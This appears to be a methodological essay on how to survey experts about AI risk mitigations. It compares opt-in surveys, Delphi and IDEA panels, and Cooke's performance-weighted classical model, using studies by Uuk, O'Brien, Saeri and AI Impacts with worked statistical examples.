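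Non-response is a separate problem. In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents (98%) favoured third-party audits. Even if all 41 experts who did not reply opposed them, 54% of those invited would still be in favour. Non-response could change the results of the study by Uuk and colleagues much more. A measure that 80% of their respondents support has about 61 supporters, and nobody knows what the 227 invited experts who did not respond think. Support among everyone invited could therefore lie anywhere from 20% to 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows how much a result from a quarter of those invited depends on the rest having similar views.

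AI Impacts tries to make that assumption safer. It pays respondents, sends many reminders and describes the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI have no special reason to reply. It also checked whether such people were responsible for one of its best-known results, a median estimate of 5% for the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. The median was the same among researchers who had thought little about the social effects of very capable AI.

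AI Impacts' approach works because it defines experts by a mechanical rule, whether they have published at certain venues. No such rule identifies the people who understand audits or incident reporting. Schuett's team chose respondents by judgement and admitted that the list probably leaned towards people they knew. The Unjournal's reviewers worried that it leaned towards people who already cared about safety.

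One of them raised what looks like the more serious objection: some of the 50 statements came from things AI companies already did or planned to do, and staff of those companies then rated them. More generally, the list of measures comes from the AI safety literature, and the experts who judge it have read the same papers and written some of them. Shared errors therefore limit their accuracy, as they limit a forum's. A measure missing from that literature never reaches the form. Respondents in 2023 suggested another 50 practices, but too late for anyone to rate them.

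### How the question moves the answer

Wording affects experts' answers as it does everyone else's, and the 2023 survey contains some accidental examples. A statement that companies should follow a framework for enterprise risk management, which means managing all of an organisation's risks together, had a mean score of only 1.0, and more than a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". A similarly phrased statement about information security standards had a mean of 1.5. Schuett's team concluded that many respondents had not known the term "enterprise risk management" and that the survey should have explained it. Another statement said that companies should "strongly consider" releasing powerful models only through an interface they control. The team thought this wording might have raised the statement's score, because it was softer than the plain "should" used in all the others.

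Agreement scales are also biased because some people tend to agree with whatever they read. *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, a literature review, cites evidence of this tendency and several studies in which asking about something directly measured it better than asking for agreement. An example is "How good or bad is your health?" instead of "Do you agree that your health is good?" For a mitigation measure, the better question would be how much it would reduce the risk, with answers from "not at all" to "almost completely".

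Acquiescence bias sometimes leads researchers to overestimate the share of people who hold a political belief by 40 or 50 percentage points, according to *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*. Those were surveys of the public, and one explanation is that people tend to agree when a question is new to them. Experts answering questions about their own subject should do this less, and the number who admitted to not knowing what enterprise risk management was is mildly reassuring. But if experts do it at all, they will do it most with obscure measures, and that would change the ranking of the measures as well as the general level of support.

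The best evidence on wording comes from surveys that deliberately vary it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. A randomly chosen half gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by given years. The rest gave the year by which AI would reach it with a given probability. Both formats ask for the same information, yet for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date with a 50% chance was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

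Another pair of questions produced an even larger gap. The researchers put the 50% date at 2047 when asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply, but at 2116 when asked about every *occupation*. This comparison is less controlled, because those who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, a policymaker who had seen only one of the results would have formed a very different view from one who had seen only the other.

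Researchers surveying experts about measures could run the same test by giving half of them a different wording, but the samples are small. If 76 experts split into two groups of 38 and about 80% of each support a measure, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 18 percentage points between the groups. The test would miss any wording effect smaller than that, and the three leading measures in Uuk and colleagues' survey are much closer together. With a panel as large as the one Saeri and colleagues consulted over several rounds, the margin would fall to about ten points.

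### A hundred and five research areas

Experts cannot know everything on a long list, so a survey can let them rate only the part they know. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues did this in *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered technical research on making AI reliable and secure. They drew up 105 research areas in 20 categories, mainly from the literature, and revised the list with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of important papers in each area, and 53 took part. Each chose the categories that matched their expertise and rated areas within them.

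Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

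| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
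| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The numbers in brackets matter more than the scores. Respondents made 546 assessments, about five for each of the 105 areas, but these were unevenly spread. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either scale, but kept areas with three. The top area has a perfect score for importance because all three people who rated it strongly agreed. If one of them had ticked "agree" instead, its promise score would be 19.83 and it would rank third. If that person had ticked "neutral", it would rank sixth.

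The area in sixth place, with 16 raters, arguably deserves more attention from funders. A perfect average is much harder to get from 16 people than from three, so a list sorted by average tends to put areas with few raters at the top and bottom.

Different people also rated different areas. If specialists in testing rate more generously than specialists in security, or favour their own subject more, testing will rank higher for that reason alone. Asking people to rate only the areas they know makes each rating better informed but makes the areas harder to compare. The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether specialists favoured their own subjects.

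Multiplying the averages treats "agree" as exactly twice "disagree", but only because the scale starts at 1. A scale from 0 to 4 would record the same opinions, yet the order of some areas would change. Research into how language models reason, with three or four raters, scores 17.5 and ranks above research into evaluation methods, with 14 or 15 raters, at 17.4. On the 0 to 4 scale, it ranks below evaluation methods, by 10.0 to 10.1. O'Brien and colleagues also meant to limit their list of the 15 most promising areas to those averaging at least 4 for both importance and tractability, but two of the 15 average only 3.86 and 3.5 for tractability.

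They describe the results as "directional", and the survey is informative at that level. Nine of the top 15 areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, while theoretical work on how machine learning functions ranks near the bottom. No single rater could have produced that pattern. It also fits the high scores that experts gave tests of dangerous capabilities in 2023, although the two groups of experts are unlikely to be fully independent.

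In the comments, one respondent worried that research into predicting new abilities, the top-ranked area, would also help people build more capable and dangerous systems, which could cancel out its benefits for safety. The three people who gave the area full marks for importance may have considered this and dismissed it, or may never have thought of it. Because everyone answered once and alone, they had no chance to read the objection and change their ratings.

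## The case for anonymous rounds and discussion: Delphi and the IDEA protocol

In the *Delphi method*, experts first answer privately. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the group's answers and reasons, including objections, without names, and they answer again, often more than once. In a second round, Schuett's team could have explained "enterprise risk management" to the experts who did not know the term and asked everyone to rate the 50 extra practices that respondents had suggested.

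### From bomb estimates to forecasts

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked for the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, although nobody could check which answer was right.

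The work stayed secret for ten years, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the method publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They gave its aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. Consensus was no longer the goal four years later, when Dalkey (1967) wrote in *Delphi* that the organisers make no particular attempt to reach unanimity and that a spread of opinions in the last round is normal. People still confuse the earlier and later aims, and much of the criticism of Delphi applies only to the earlier one.

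The method spread quickly, mostly among companies that wanted to forecast new technology. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) guessed that organisations had finished, begun or planned well over a hundred such studies.

### What each step is for

Dalkey designed the procedure to counter three faults of committees. The member who talks most tends to sway the group, although how much someone talks is not significantly correlated with their knowledge. Much of the discussion is irrelevant or repetitive, which he called "noise". Members also feel pressure to compromise.

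Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant talkers and famous names, because nobody can see who gave which answer. It also prevents the herding that early votes cause on a forum. Written summaries between rounds cut out most of the noise. The organiser takes the median of the final answers, which relieves the pressure to compromise because members never have to agree on a joint answer.

Suppose a panel estimates how much mandatory audits would cut a risk. After the first round, the organiser reports that the median answer is 20% and that the middle half of the answers lie between 10% and 35%. An expert who answered 60% must then defend that number or reconsider it. The others read any defence in the next round and can send counter-arguments, which the organiser passes on. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires.

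Dalkey points out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further away, and the same holds in reverse. This is true even if the whole panel is badly wrong, so it is only a reason to prefer the median to one expert picked at random.

### When to stop

The organiser also needs a rule for ending the rounds. Stopping when the answers agree is a poor rule, because they will probably agree eventually, whatever the cause. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that in most cases the spread of answers narrows with every round.

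Stopping when the answers stop changing is safer. An exercise can then end with two stable camps, which is an acceptable result. Another option is to fix the number of rounds in advance, so that nobody can stop when the results suit them. Extra rounds may not help. In a small RAND experiment, the answers were more accurate in the second round than in the fourth and last. Dalkey could not tell whether the participants were tired or had run out of relevant information.

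### Discussion without a joint answer

Written feedback is a slow way to clear up a misunderstanding. One expert may take "audit" to mean a review of a company's documents and expect it to cut a risk by 5%. Another may take it to mean weeks of testing the model and expect 40%. They might agree about both kinds of audit, and would discover this quickly if they talked.

The *IDEA protocol* (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi that lets the experts talk to each other. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, traces it to the Australian government's requests for help with biosecurity decisions.

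Experts first investigate the questions without consulting each other, though they may use any source and talk to anyone outside the panel. Each then sends in a private estimate, and the organiser returns a graph of all the estimates under code names. A facilitator leads a discussion by telephone, by email or in person, picking out contrasting answers and asking what could make the true value high or low. Afterwards everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically.

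Hemming and colleagues say the discussion is meant to settle what the words mean, share evidence and test the reasoning, not to produce consensus. They also advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first round, because experts may anchor on any number they see, even an irrelevant one.

Talking brings back some of the risk that Dalkey wanted to avoid, since a confident speaker can still dominate a conference call. The private second estimate limits the damage, because someone who was talked over can keep the old number without telling anyone. (Researchers have tested whether discussion makes the final numbers more accurate, with mixed results.)

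The IDEA protocol suits a short list of measures much better than a long one. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 participants and no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, the 108 combinations of measure and risk in the survey by Uuk and colleagues would take five to seven days, and the experts would have to assess them all again in the second round. Hemming and colleagues suggest splitting the questions among several panels when time is short, but different people would then rate different items, which was also a problem in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Using a survey to find the ten leading measures and then an IDEA panel to assess them looks like a more sensible use of time.

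### Four numbers from each expert

For each quantity, an expert in an IDEA panel gives four numbers, in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. the confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values

Experts give the extremes first so that they think about how the value could be very low or very high before settling on a best guess. A confidence of 70% means that, over ten similar questions, the truth should fall inside the expert's interval about seven times. The minimum confidence is 50%, because a lower figure would mean that the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside their own interval, which people rarely believe. For the probability of a single event, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best value, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

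Two experts' intervals are hard to compare if one is 60% confident and the other 90%, so the analyst converts them all to a common level, typically 80% or 90%. Let *L* be the lowest value, *U* the highest, *B* the best guess, *C* the stated confidence and *S* the common level. Then

$$\text{new low} = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C} \qquad \text{new high} = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose an expert's best guess is that a measure would cut a risk by 30%, and the expert is 60% confident that the true figure lies between 20% and 45%. The interval extends 10 points below the best guess and 15 points above it. To reach 80% confidence, the analyst multiplies both distances by 80/60, which makes them about 13.3 and 20. The new interval runs from about 16.7% to 50%, and the best guess stays at 30%.

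Hemming and colleagues cite a study in which experts were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and the analyst adjusted the interval afterwards. This is a reason not to ask everyone for an 80% interval in the first place.

The scaling is only a convenience. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, each side of the interval would need to widen by about half instead of a third, and the interval would run from 14.8% to 52.8%. Hemming and colleagues find that such refinements make little difference to the graphs or the discussion, and they tell experts to correct any adjusted interval that doesn't match their view.

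If scaling pushes an interval past a natural limit, the analyst cuts it off there. For the size of a reduction in risk, that limit should not be zero, because a measure can backfire, as one respondent to O'Brien and colleagues feared about research into predicting new abilities. The scale should allow negative reductions so that experts can record such a fear.

### Averaging the intervals

The analyst usually combines the panel's answers by taking plain averages of the adjusted lows, the best guesses and the adjusted highs separately. Here is an invented panel of three judging the same measure.

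| Expert | Low, best, high (%) | Confidence | Adjusted to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20, 30, 45 | 60% | 16.7, 30, 50 |
| Second | 5, 12, 20 | 80% | 5, 12, 20 |
| Third | 40, 60, 70 | 50% | 28, 60, 76 |
| Average | | | 16.6, 34, 48.7 |

Two of the three experts' best guesses, 12% and 60%, lie outside the group's interval. The interval's width is the average of the individual widths, so it reflects how unsure each expert is but not how much they disagree. Hemming and colleagues recommend publishing every expert's second-round estimate alongside the average. They also cite large re-analyses in which this kind of averaging did poorly compared with fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions.

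Hemming and colleagues also show how far a single extreme answer can pull the average. In their example, a panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. The average best guess was 10.16 in the first round and 0.32 in the second, after discussion, against a true value of 0.14. Only three experts changed their answers, and all but one member of the panel had started at or below 0.50. The discussion did correct the outlier, but using the median instead of the average would also have dealt with it, since the first-round median was no higher than 0.50.

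### A Delphi with 272 experts

The largest recent Delphi study on AI, by Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, covered 24 risks. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the ratings, other experts' comments and summaries of those comments, and could revise their earlier answers.

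Under business as usual, 18 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Five of them stayed above 10% in the scenario where governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against the risks. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment). No risk fell below 5%.

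The table shows four of the risks the panel judged most severe. The last column gives the reduction as a share of the starting figure.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

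The last column does not establish that races between developers are easier to tame than concentrations of power. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger risks may fall further simply because they have more room to fall. This can't be the whole explanation, since competitive dynamics started lowest of the four and fell by about as many points as dangerous capabilities. But the experts weren't told what the pragmatic efforts were. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short on purpose and accept that different experts may have imagined different packages of policies, such as audits or an international agreement, so the drop can't be attributed to any particular measure.

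Citing the study as a ranking of measures would therefore be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues state that they did not ask which mitigations would work, which ones to adopt or how tractable each risk is. They propose a separate Delphi on the effectiveness and tractability of mitigations. A ranking of measures could look very different from a ranking of risks, because no available measure may reduce the worst risk much, while a moderate risk may be easy to fix.

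Some of the results also come from fewer experts than the size of the panel suggests. Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable about, so the number of raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10%. In RAND's early exercises, Dalkey found no significant correlation between people's ratings of their own competence and their accuracy, although groups of more confident people were slightly but consistently more accurate.

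### What the rounds changed

Saeri and colleagues use the experts' comments, not statistics, to illustrate how ratings changed between rounds. One expert had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to the risks of many AI systems interacting, and changed this to "highly vulnerable" after reading what others had written. Another raised their rating of the responsibility of governments and standards bodies for AI that performs worse for some groups, and attributed the change to further reflection. A third acknowledged being outside the consensus but kept their view, insisting that every part of the AI industry is highly vulnerable to false information because nobody has a way to check facts at scale. The comments show that some experts had reasons for changing their ratings and that others felt free to keep theirs, but not how common either was.

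Some misunderstandings persisted through all three rounds. Most of the panel rated users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems. One expert objected that users suffer the harm but are not the ones exposed to the attack, which is partly a dispute about the word "vulnerable". Another asked whether "harm" meant all the harm AI does or only the harm beyond what would happen without it. Experts also disagreed about whether the victims in the AI welfare risk were the systems or people, and Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts. An IDEA discussion is meant to catch these problems. The panel of 272 was too large for a single conversation, but a dozen members could have talked through the questions before the second round.

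Other disagreements were about substance. The experts' typical estimates of harm clustered around the middle of the scale, but the experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no track record, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Disputes over who is vulnerable were mostly factual, according to Saeri and colleagues, so better evidence could settle them. The experts' disputes over responsibility were mostly about values, such as how much a company that supplies computing power is to blame for what its customers do. More rounds would not settle disputes about values, and a Delphi on measures would face similar ones if it asked which measures are fair.

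The panel also didn't agree on a short list of top concerns. When every expert could pick three of the 24 risks, 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. If the experts had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them.

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of the experts being within one point of the median on a five-point scale, with a majority choosing the median itself. They give the required majority as more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in a supplement. By their count, 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They take this to mean that experts agree most about the extremes.

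The formula probably accounts for part of that gap. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of the experts answered 5, so the majority the rule requires is nearly reached. With a median of 3, few experts may have chosen 3, because the answers could be split between 2 and 4. The other half of the rule, which counts answers within a point of the median, favors a median of 3 because three answers qualify, compared with two for a median of 5. Anyone planning a Delphi on measures should test the consensus rule on invented answers before using it.

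### Agreement without learning

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and useful at most as an informal aid to thinking. A fundamental objection to the method is that repeated rounds can produce agreement because people see the group's middle answer and move towards it, whether or not they have learned anything.

Conformity alone could change how the nine people in the earlier example rank measures A, B and C. Four of them thought A would cut the risk by 50%, and five thought 5%. Suppose that in each of two further rounds everyone moves halfway to the group's median without hearing a new argument. The four go from 50% to 27.5% and then to 16.25%, while the five stay at 5%. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 45 points to about 11, and A's mean falls from 25% to 10%. If the same thing happens with the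 other measures, B ends with a mean of 10.2% and takes first place from A.

The medians have not changed, because people who move towards the median without crossing it leave it where it was. This is a good reason to prefer the median in a Delphi. But the spread has narrowed, and it now suggests far more agreement than is justified.

Delphi's own rules may add to the drift. Experts whose answers fall outside the middle range have to write a justification, which they can avoid by moving their answers into the range. Those near the median never have to justify their answers, even if they all got their view from the same essay. Experts who feel out of place may also leave. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, 58 of the 272 experts did not complete all three rounds. Organisers can check whether such losses matter by comparing the first answers of those who left with the first answers of those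 who stayed.

An early RAND experiment suggests that social pressure explains only part of the convergence between rounds. One group answered 20 factual questions, saw feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice, with neither feedback nor a reminder of their first answers. The answers converged about as much in both groups on 18 of the 20 questions, so thinking again brings people closer even without feedback. Feedback did have some effect. The middle half of the second answers fell within the range of the middle half of the first answers on all 20 questions with feedback, but on only 13 without it. Dalkey attributed this effect to social pressure, new information or both, but could not separate them.

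Dalkey's later experiments suggest that people changed their answers partly to conform and partly because of what they knew. How far they moved depended on their distance from the group's median and also on their distance from the truth, which should not have mattered if they were only conforming. However, these were students answering almanac questions, and many of them probably half-remembered something relevant. People judging a new AI rule have much less to remember, so the pull of the median may be relatively stronger.

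Consensus is worth having when people still agree after hearing the best case against their view, and when they could have kept a different answer without penalty. Agreement under pressure can produce the same numbers, so to tell the difference readers need the spread and the reasons alongside the median, and the first-round answers alongside the last. For example, Hemming and colleagues plot each expert's two estimates on the same line of a graph, which shows who changed their estimate and by how much. Only the first answers are independent, because all the experts then read the same summary and may pick up the same mistake from it.

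From a report that gives only the final median for measure A, readers would learn that the group expects a cut of 5%. A better report would also show that four of the nine started at 50% and came down to about 16% without giving a reason. A funder who read that would want to talk to the four before dropping A from the list.

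## The case for weighting experts by test results

A funder who hears from the four people who believe in measure A and the five who don't may end up with two plausible stories and no way to choose between them. In 1988 Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed testing the experts. Besides the main questions, each expert answers some *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. Experts who do better on these get more weight in the group's result. This is called *performance weighting*, and Cooke's version, the *classical model*, is the best known.

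Its premise is that knowing a subject and knowing how far to trust one's own knowledge are different skills. Someone can have the first without the second, as Experts in Uncertainty's *Introducing structured expert judgement* points out. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, examined 33 professional studies that used the model between 2006 and early 2015. All the participants were established experts answering questions from their own fields. By the usual 5% standard of statistics, the answers of 87 were compatible with the confidence they had stated, and those of 233 were not. In about a fifth of the studies nobody passed. (Seniority and citations are poor guides to who will.)

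Another argument for weighting experts by test results is political. Any expert's view suits some interested party, so an official who follows one expert invites a charge of bias. In *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke and Goossens (1999) argue that looking for disinterested experts doesn't help, because "they have jobs, mortgages and professional reputations" and would disagree anyway. They want the interested parties to accept the scoring method before anyone knows whom it favours. An AI company and a campaign group that had both agreed to the test could not easily reject the result just because they disliked it.

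### Scoring calibration

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first number, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. The first and third numbers therefore always form a 90% interval, whereas experts in an IDEA panel choose their own confidence level.

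The three numbers create four ranges, and over many questions the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. *Calibration* is the match between those stated chances and what happens. Let *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) be the expected shares, *s* the shares observed over *N* seed questions, and χ²₃ a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how far counts stray by luck. (There are three degrees of freedom because three of the shares determine the fourth.) The score is

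$$\text{calibration} = P\left(\chi^2_3 > 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The sum is zero when the shares match exactly, and an empty range adds nothing. The score is the chance that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck.

If an expert's counts in the four ranges are 1, 4, 4 and 1 on ten seed questions, each outer range adds 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05), or 0.069, and each inner range adds 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or −0.047. The sum is 0.044, which gives 0.89 when multiplied by 20. A chi-square variable exceeds that 83% of the time, so the expert scores 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4 has a sum of 1.36, which gives 27.3 when multiplied by 20, and scores about 0.000005.

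| Truths in the four ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 9, 1 | 0.003 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 0.000005 |

The score penalises bias as well as overconfidence. The expert with counts of 0, 0, 9 and 1 gave 90% intervals that contained nine of the ten true values, as they should, but scores badly because all ten values were above the expert's middle estimates.

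The calibration score can also change sharply with a single answer. If one of the low misses in the third row had fallen just inside the interval, the score would have risen from 0.10 to 0.31, tripling that expert's weight. Cooke and Goossens acknowledge that calibration is a "fast" function and recommend removing seed questions one at a time to see whether the group's result stays about the same.

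Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, describe two experts who give identical intervals on ten questions. One expert's middle estimate is exactly right on four of them, but that expert scores 0.39 and the other 0.83, because the method counts a true value equal to the middle estimate as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05. That is sensible, but weights are proportional to scores, so if the two experts were otherwise equal, the one with the better estimates would get less than half the other's weight.

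Critics also object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, as Calleo (2026) reports in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. Under a proper scoring rule, honest answers give the best expected score. As the second row of the table shows, an expert who was sure that all ten intervals held the truth could raise their score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately spoiling two answers. Colson and Cooke claim only that honesty is the best policy over a large number of questions. In practice, few experts could be sure enough of ten answers to try this.

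### Why vague experts don't win

An expert could protect a calibration score by giving very wide intervals, so the model also scores *information*, which is how tightly an expert's answers concentrate probability. For each question, the analyst finds the range that covers every expert's numbers (and the true answer, for a seed question) and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how far the expert's distribution differs from an even spread of probability across that range.

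On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 spreads the probability evenly and gets an information score of zero. Answers of 20, 30 and 40 score 1.16, and answers of 25, 30 and 35 score 1.77. An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score over the seed questions, so an expert who always spreads the probability evenly gets no weight, however good their calibration.

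Overconfident experts still score poorly when their calibration and information scores are multiplied. In this example, halving the interval raises the information score by about half, while a few extra misses can divide the calibration score by a hundred. The worst expert in the table would need about 160,000 times as much information to match the best, but Colson and Cooke find that information scores within a study typically vary only by a factor of about three.

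Experts below a minimum calibration score get no weight. To choose this cut-off, analysts score the weighted group on the seed questions as if it were one more expert, and keep the cut-off that gives it the highest product of calibration and information. Choosing the cut-off this way somewhat inflates the group's score, so a fair comparison with equal weights requires questions that were not used to set the weights.

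Colson and Cooke describe a study in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions and estimated the damage done by foreign species that had reached the US Great Lakes on ships. One expert had a calibration score of 0.45 and got 65% of the weight, another had 0.097 and got 35%, and the other seven got none. The expert with the most informative answers had the worst calibration score, about two in a billion. The cut-off that excluded the seven hardly mattered here, since without it they would have shared less than 1% of the weight.

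The expert who received 65% of the weight gave the least informative answers of the nine, so the method penalizes vagueness only mildly when calibration scores differ widely. Such an expert may be accurate but not very useful to someone who wants a panel to say which measures work.

A more uncomfortable result is that the usual version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert in 13 of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that adding the others would mostly dilute the best expert's judgement. That may be right statistically, but a group that recruited nine people to represent different views of AI regulation would struggle to defend a ranking based on only one of them, particularly if one more miss would have given the weight to someone else. The group should at least also publish the equally weighted result. In the Great Lakes study, the two versions had similar medians, but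 the equally weighted 90% intervals were on average 34% wider.

### From quantiles to a ranking of measures

The model has already produced something close to a ranking of countermeasures. Wittmann, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Using Structured Expert Judgment to Assess Invasive Species Prevention*, had experts judge 17 ways to stop Asian carp from swimming from the Mississippi basin into the Great Lakes, because full-scale experiments were too expensive or impossible. The table gives the leading estimates of the share of carp each measure would keep out.

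| Measure | Median | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Physically separating the two water systems | 99% | 95% to 100% |
| Electric barrier | 92% | 85% to 95% |
| Sound, bubbles and strobe lights together | 92% | 75% to 95% |

The two barriers have the same median, but the combined barrier has a worse bad case, which a list sorted by median would not show. University of Notre Dame's *Study measures how well Asian carp prevention effort will work* also reports that sound, bubbles or lights used alone might let 80% to 100% of the fish through. All three would rank near the bottom of a list of single devices.

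A panel on AI could do the same with its leading measures. Each expert would give three quantiles for the percentage by which a measure would cut a given risk, where a negative value means an increase. The analyst would then turn each set of quantiles into a distribution, spreading the probability evenly within each of the four ranges they define, and take the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

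For a ranking, the most useful output is the probability that one measure beats another, because a funder can do more with that than with the order alone. To estimate it, a computer picks an expert at random, with chances equal to the weights, draws an effect for each measure from that expert's distributions, and records which is larger. It repeats this thousands of times, and the share of draws in which a measure has the larger effect estimates the probability that it beats the other. If an expert with 65% of the weight sees an 80% chance that audits beat incident reporting, and one with 35% sees a 40% chance, the group's figure is 66%.

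Pooling the experts' estimates for each measure separately and then comparing the pools can give the wrong answer. Suppose one expert is sure that audits would cut a risk by 50% and incident reporting would cut it by 40%. Another expert, with equal weight, is sure the figures are 10% and 5%. Both are certain that audits are better. But if the analyst draws the two effects independently from the separate pools, a quarter of the draws will pair 10% for audits with 40% for reporting, so the reported probability that audits are better will be 75% instead of 100%.

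One expert's estimates can also depend on each other. For example, a weak regulator may make both audits and incident reporting less effective, so treating their effects as independent would misstate the chance that one works better than the other. Cooke and Goossens tell organisers to identify such groups of quantities beforehand and ask the experts how they are related. It may be simpler to ask directly for quantiles of the difference between the two effects, in percentage points of risk reduction.

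### Seed questions for an untried measure

Weighting experts by test results assumes, as Hanea and Nane state, that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the target questions, the ones the organiser wants answered. It is hard to know what seed questions would be suitable when the target questions concern a law that no country has tried, on a technology that may look different in a year.

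Colson and Cooke rule out testing experts on general knowledge, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on these questions than other people, and an expert's answers don't predict how they do in their own field. In an experiment that Cooke and Goossens describe, teachers at a technical college clearly beat their students on technical questions, in both calibration and information, but not on general knowledge questions.

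Hanea and Nane sort the usable questions by subject and by whether the answer already exists. The examples for AI are invented.

| | Answer comes later | Answer exists but is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable: the share of attacks a new safeguard will stop in next month's test | Reasonable: the same share in an unpublished test from last year |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonable: the effect of a new bank-fraud check, in a trial due to report soon | Last resort: the effect of an old aviation reporting rule |

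Proponents reply that a seed question need not match the target. Cooke and Goossens accept any question on which the expert could make an educated guess, even one outside the exact field of the study. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel that had no precedent for its target, so the facilitator wrote seed questions about past price changes. Hanea and Nane cite another panel, which had to judge a new combination of parasite and oyster species. Its seed questions covered the same parasite in a different oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster.

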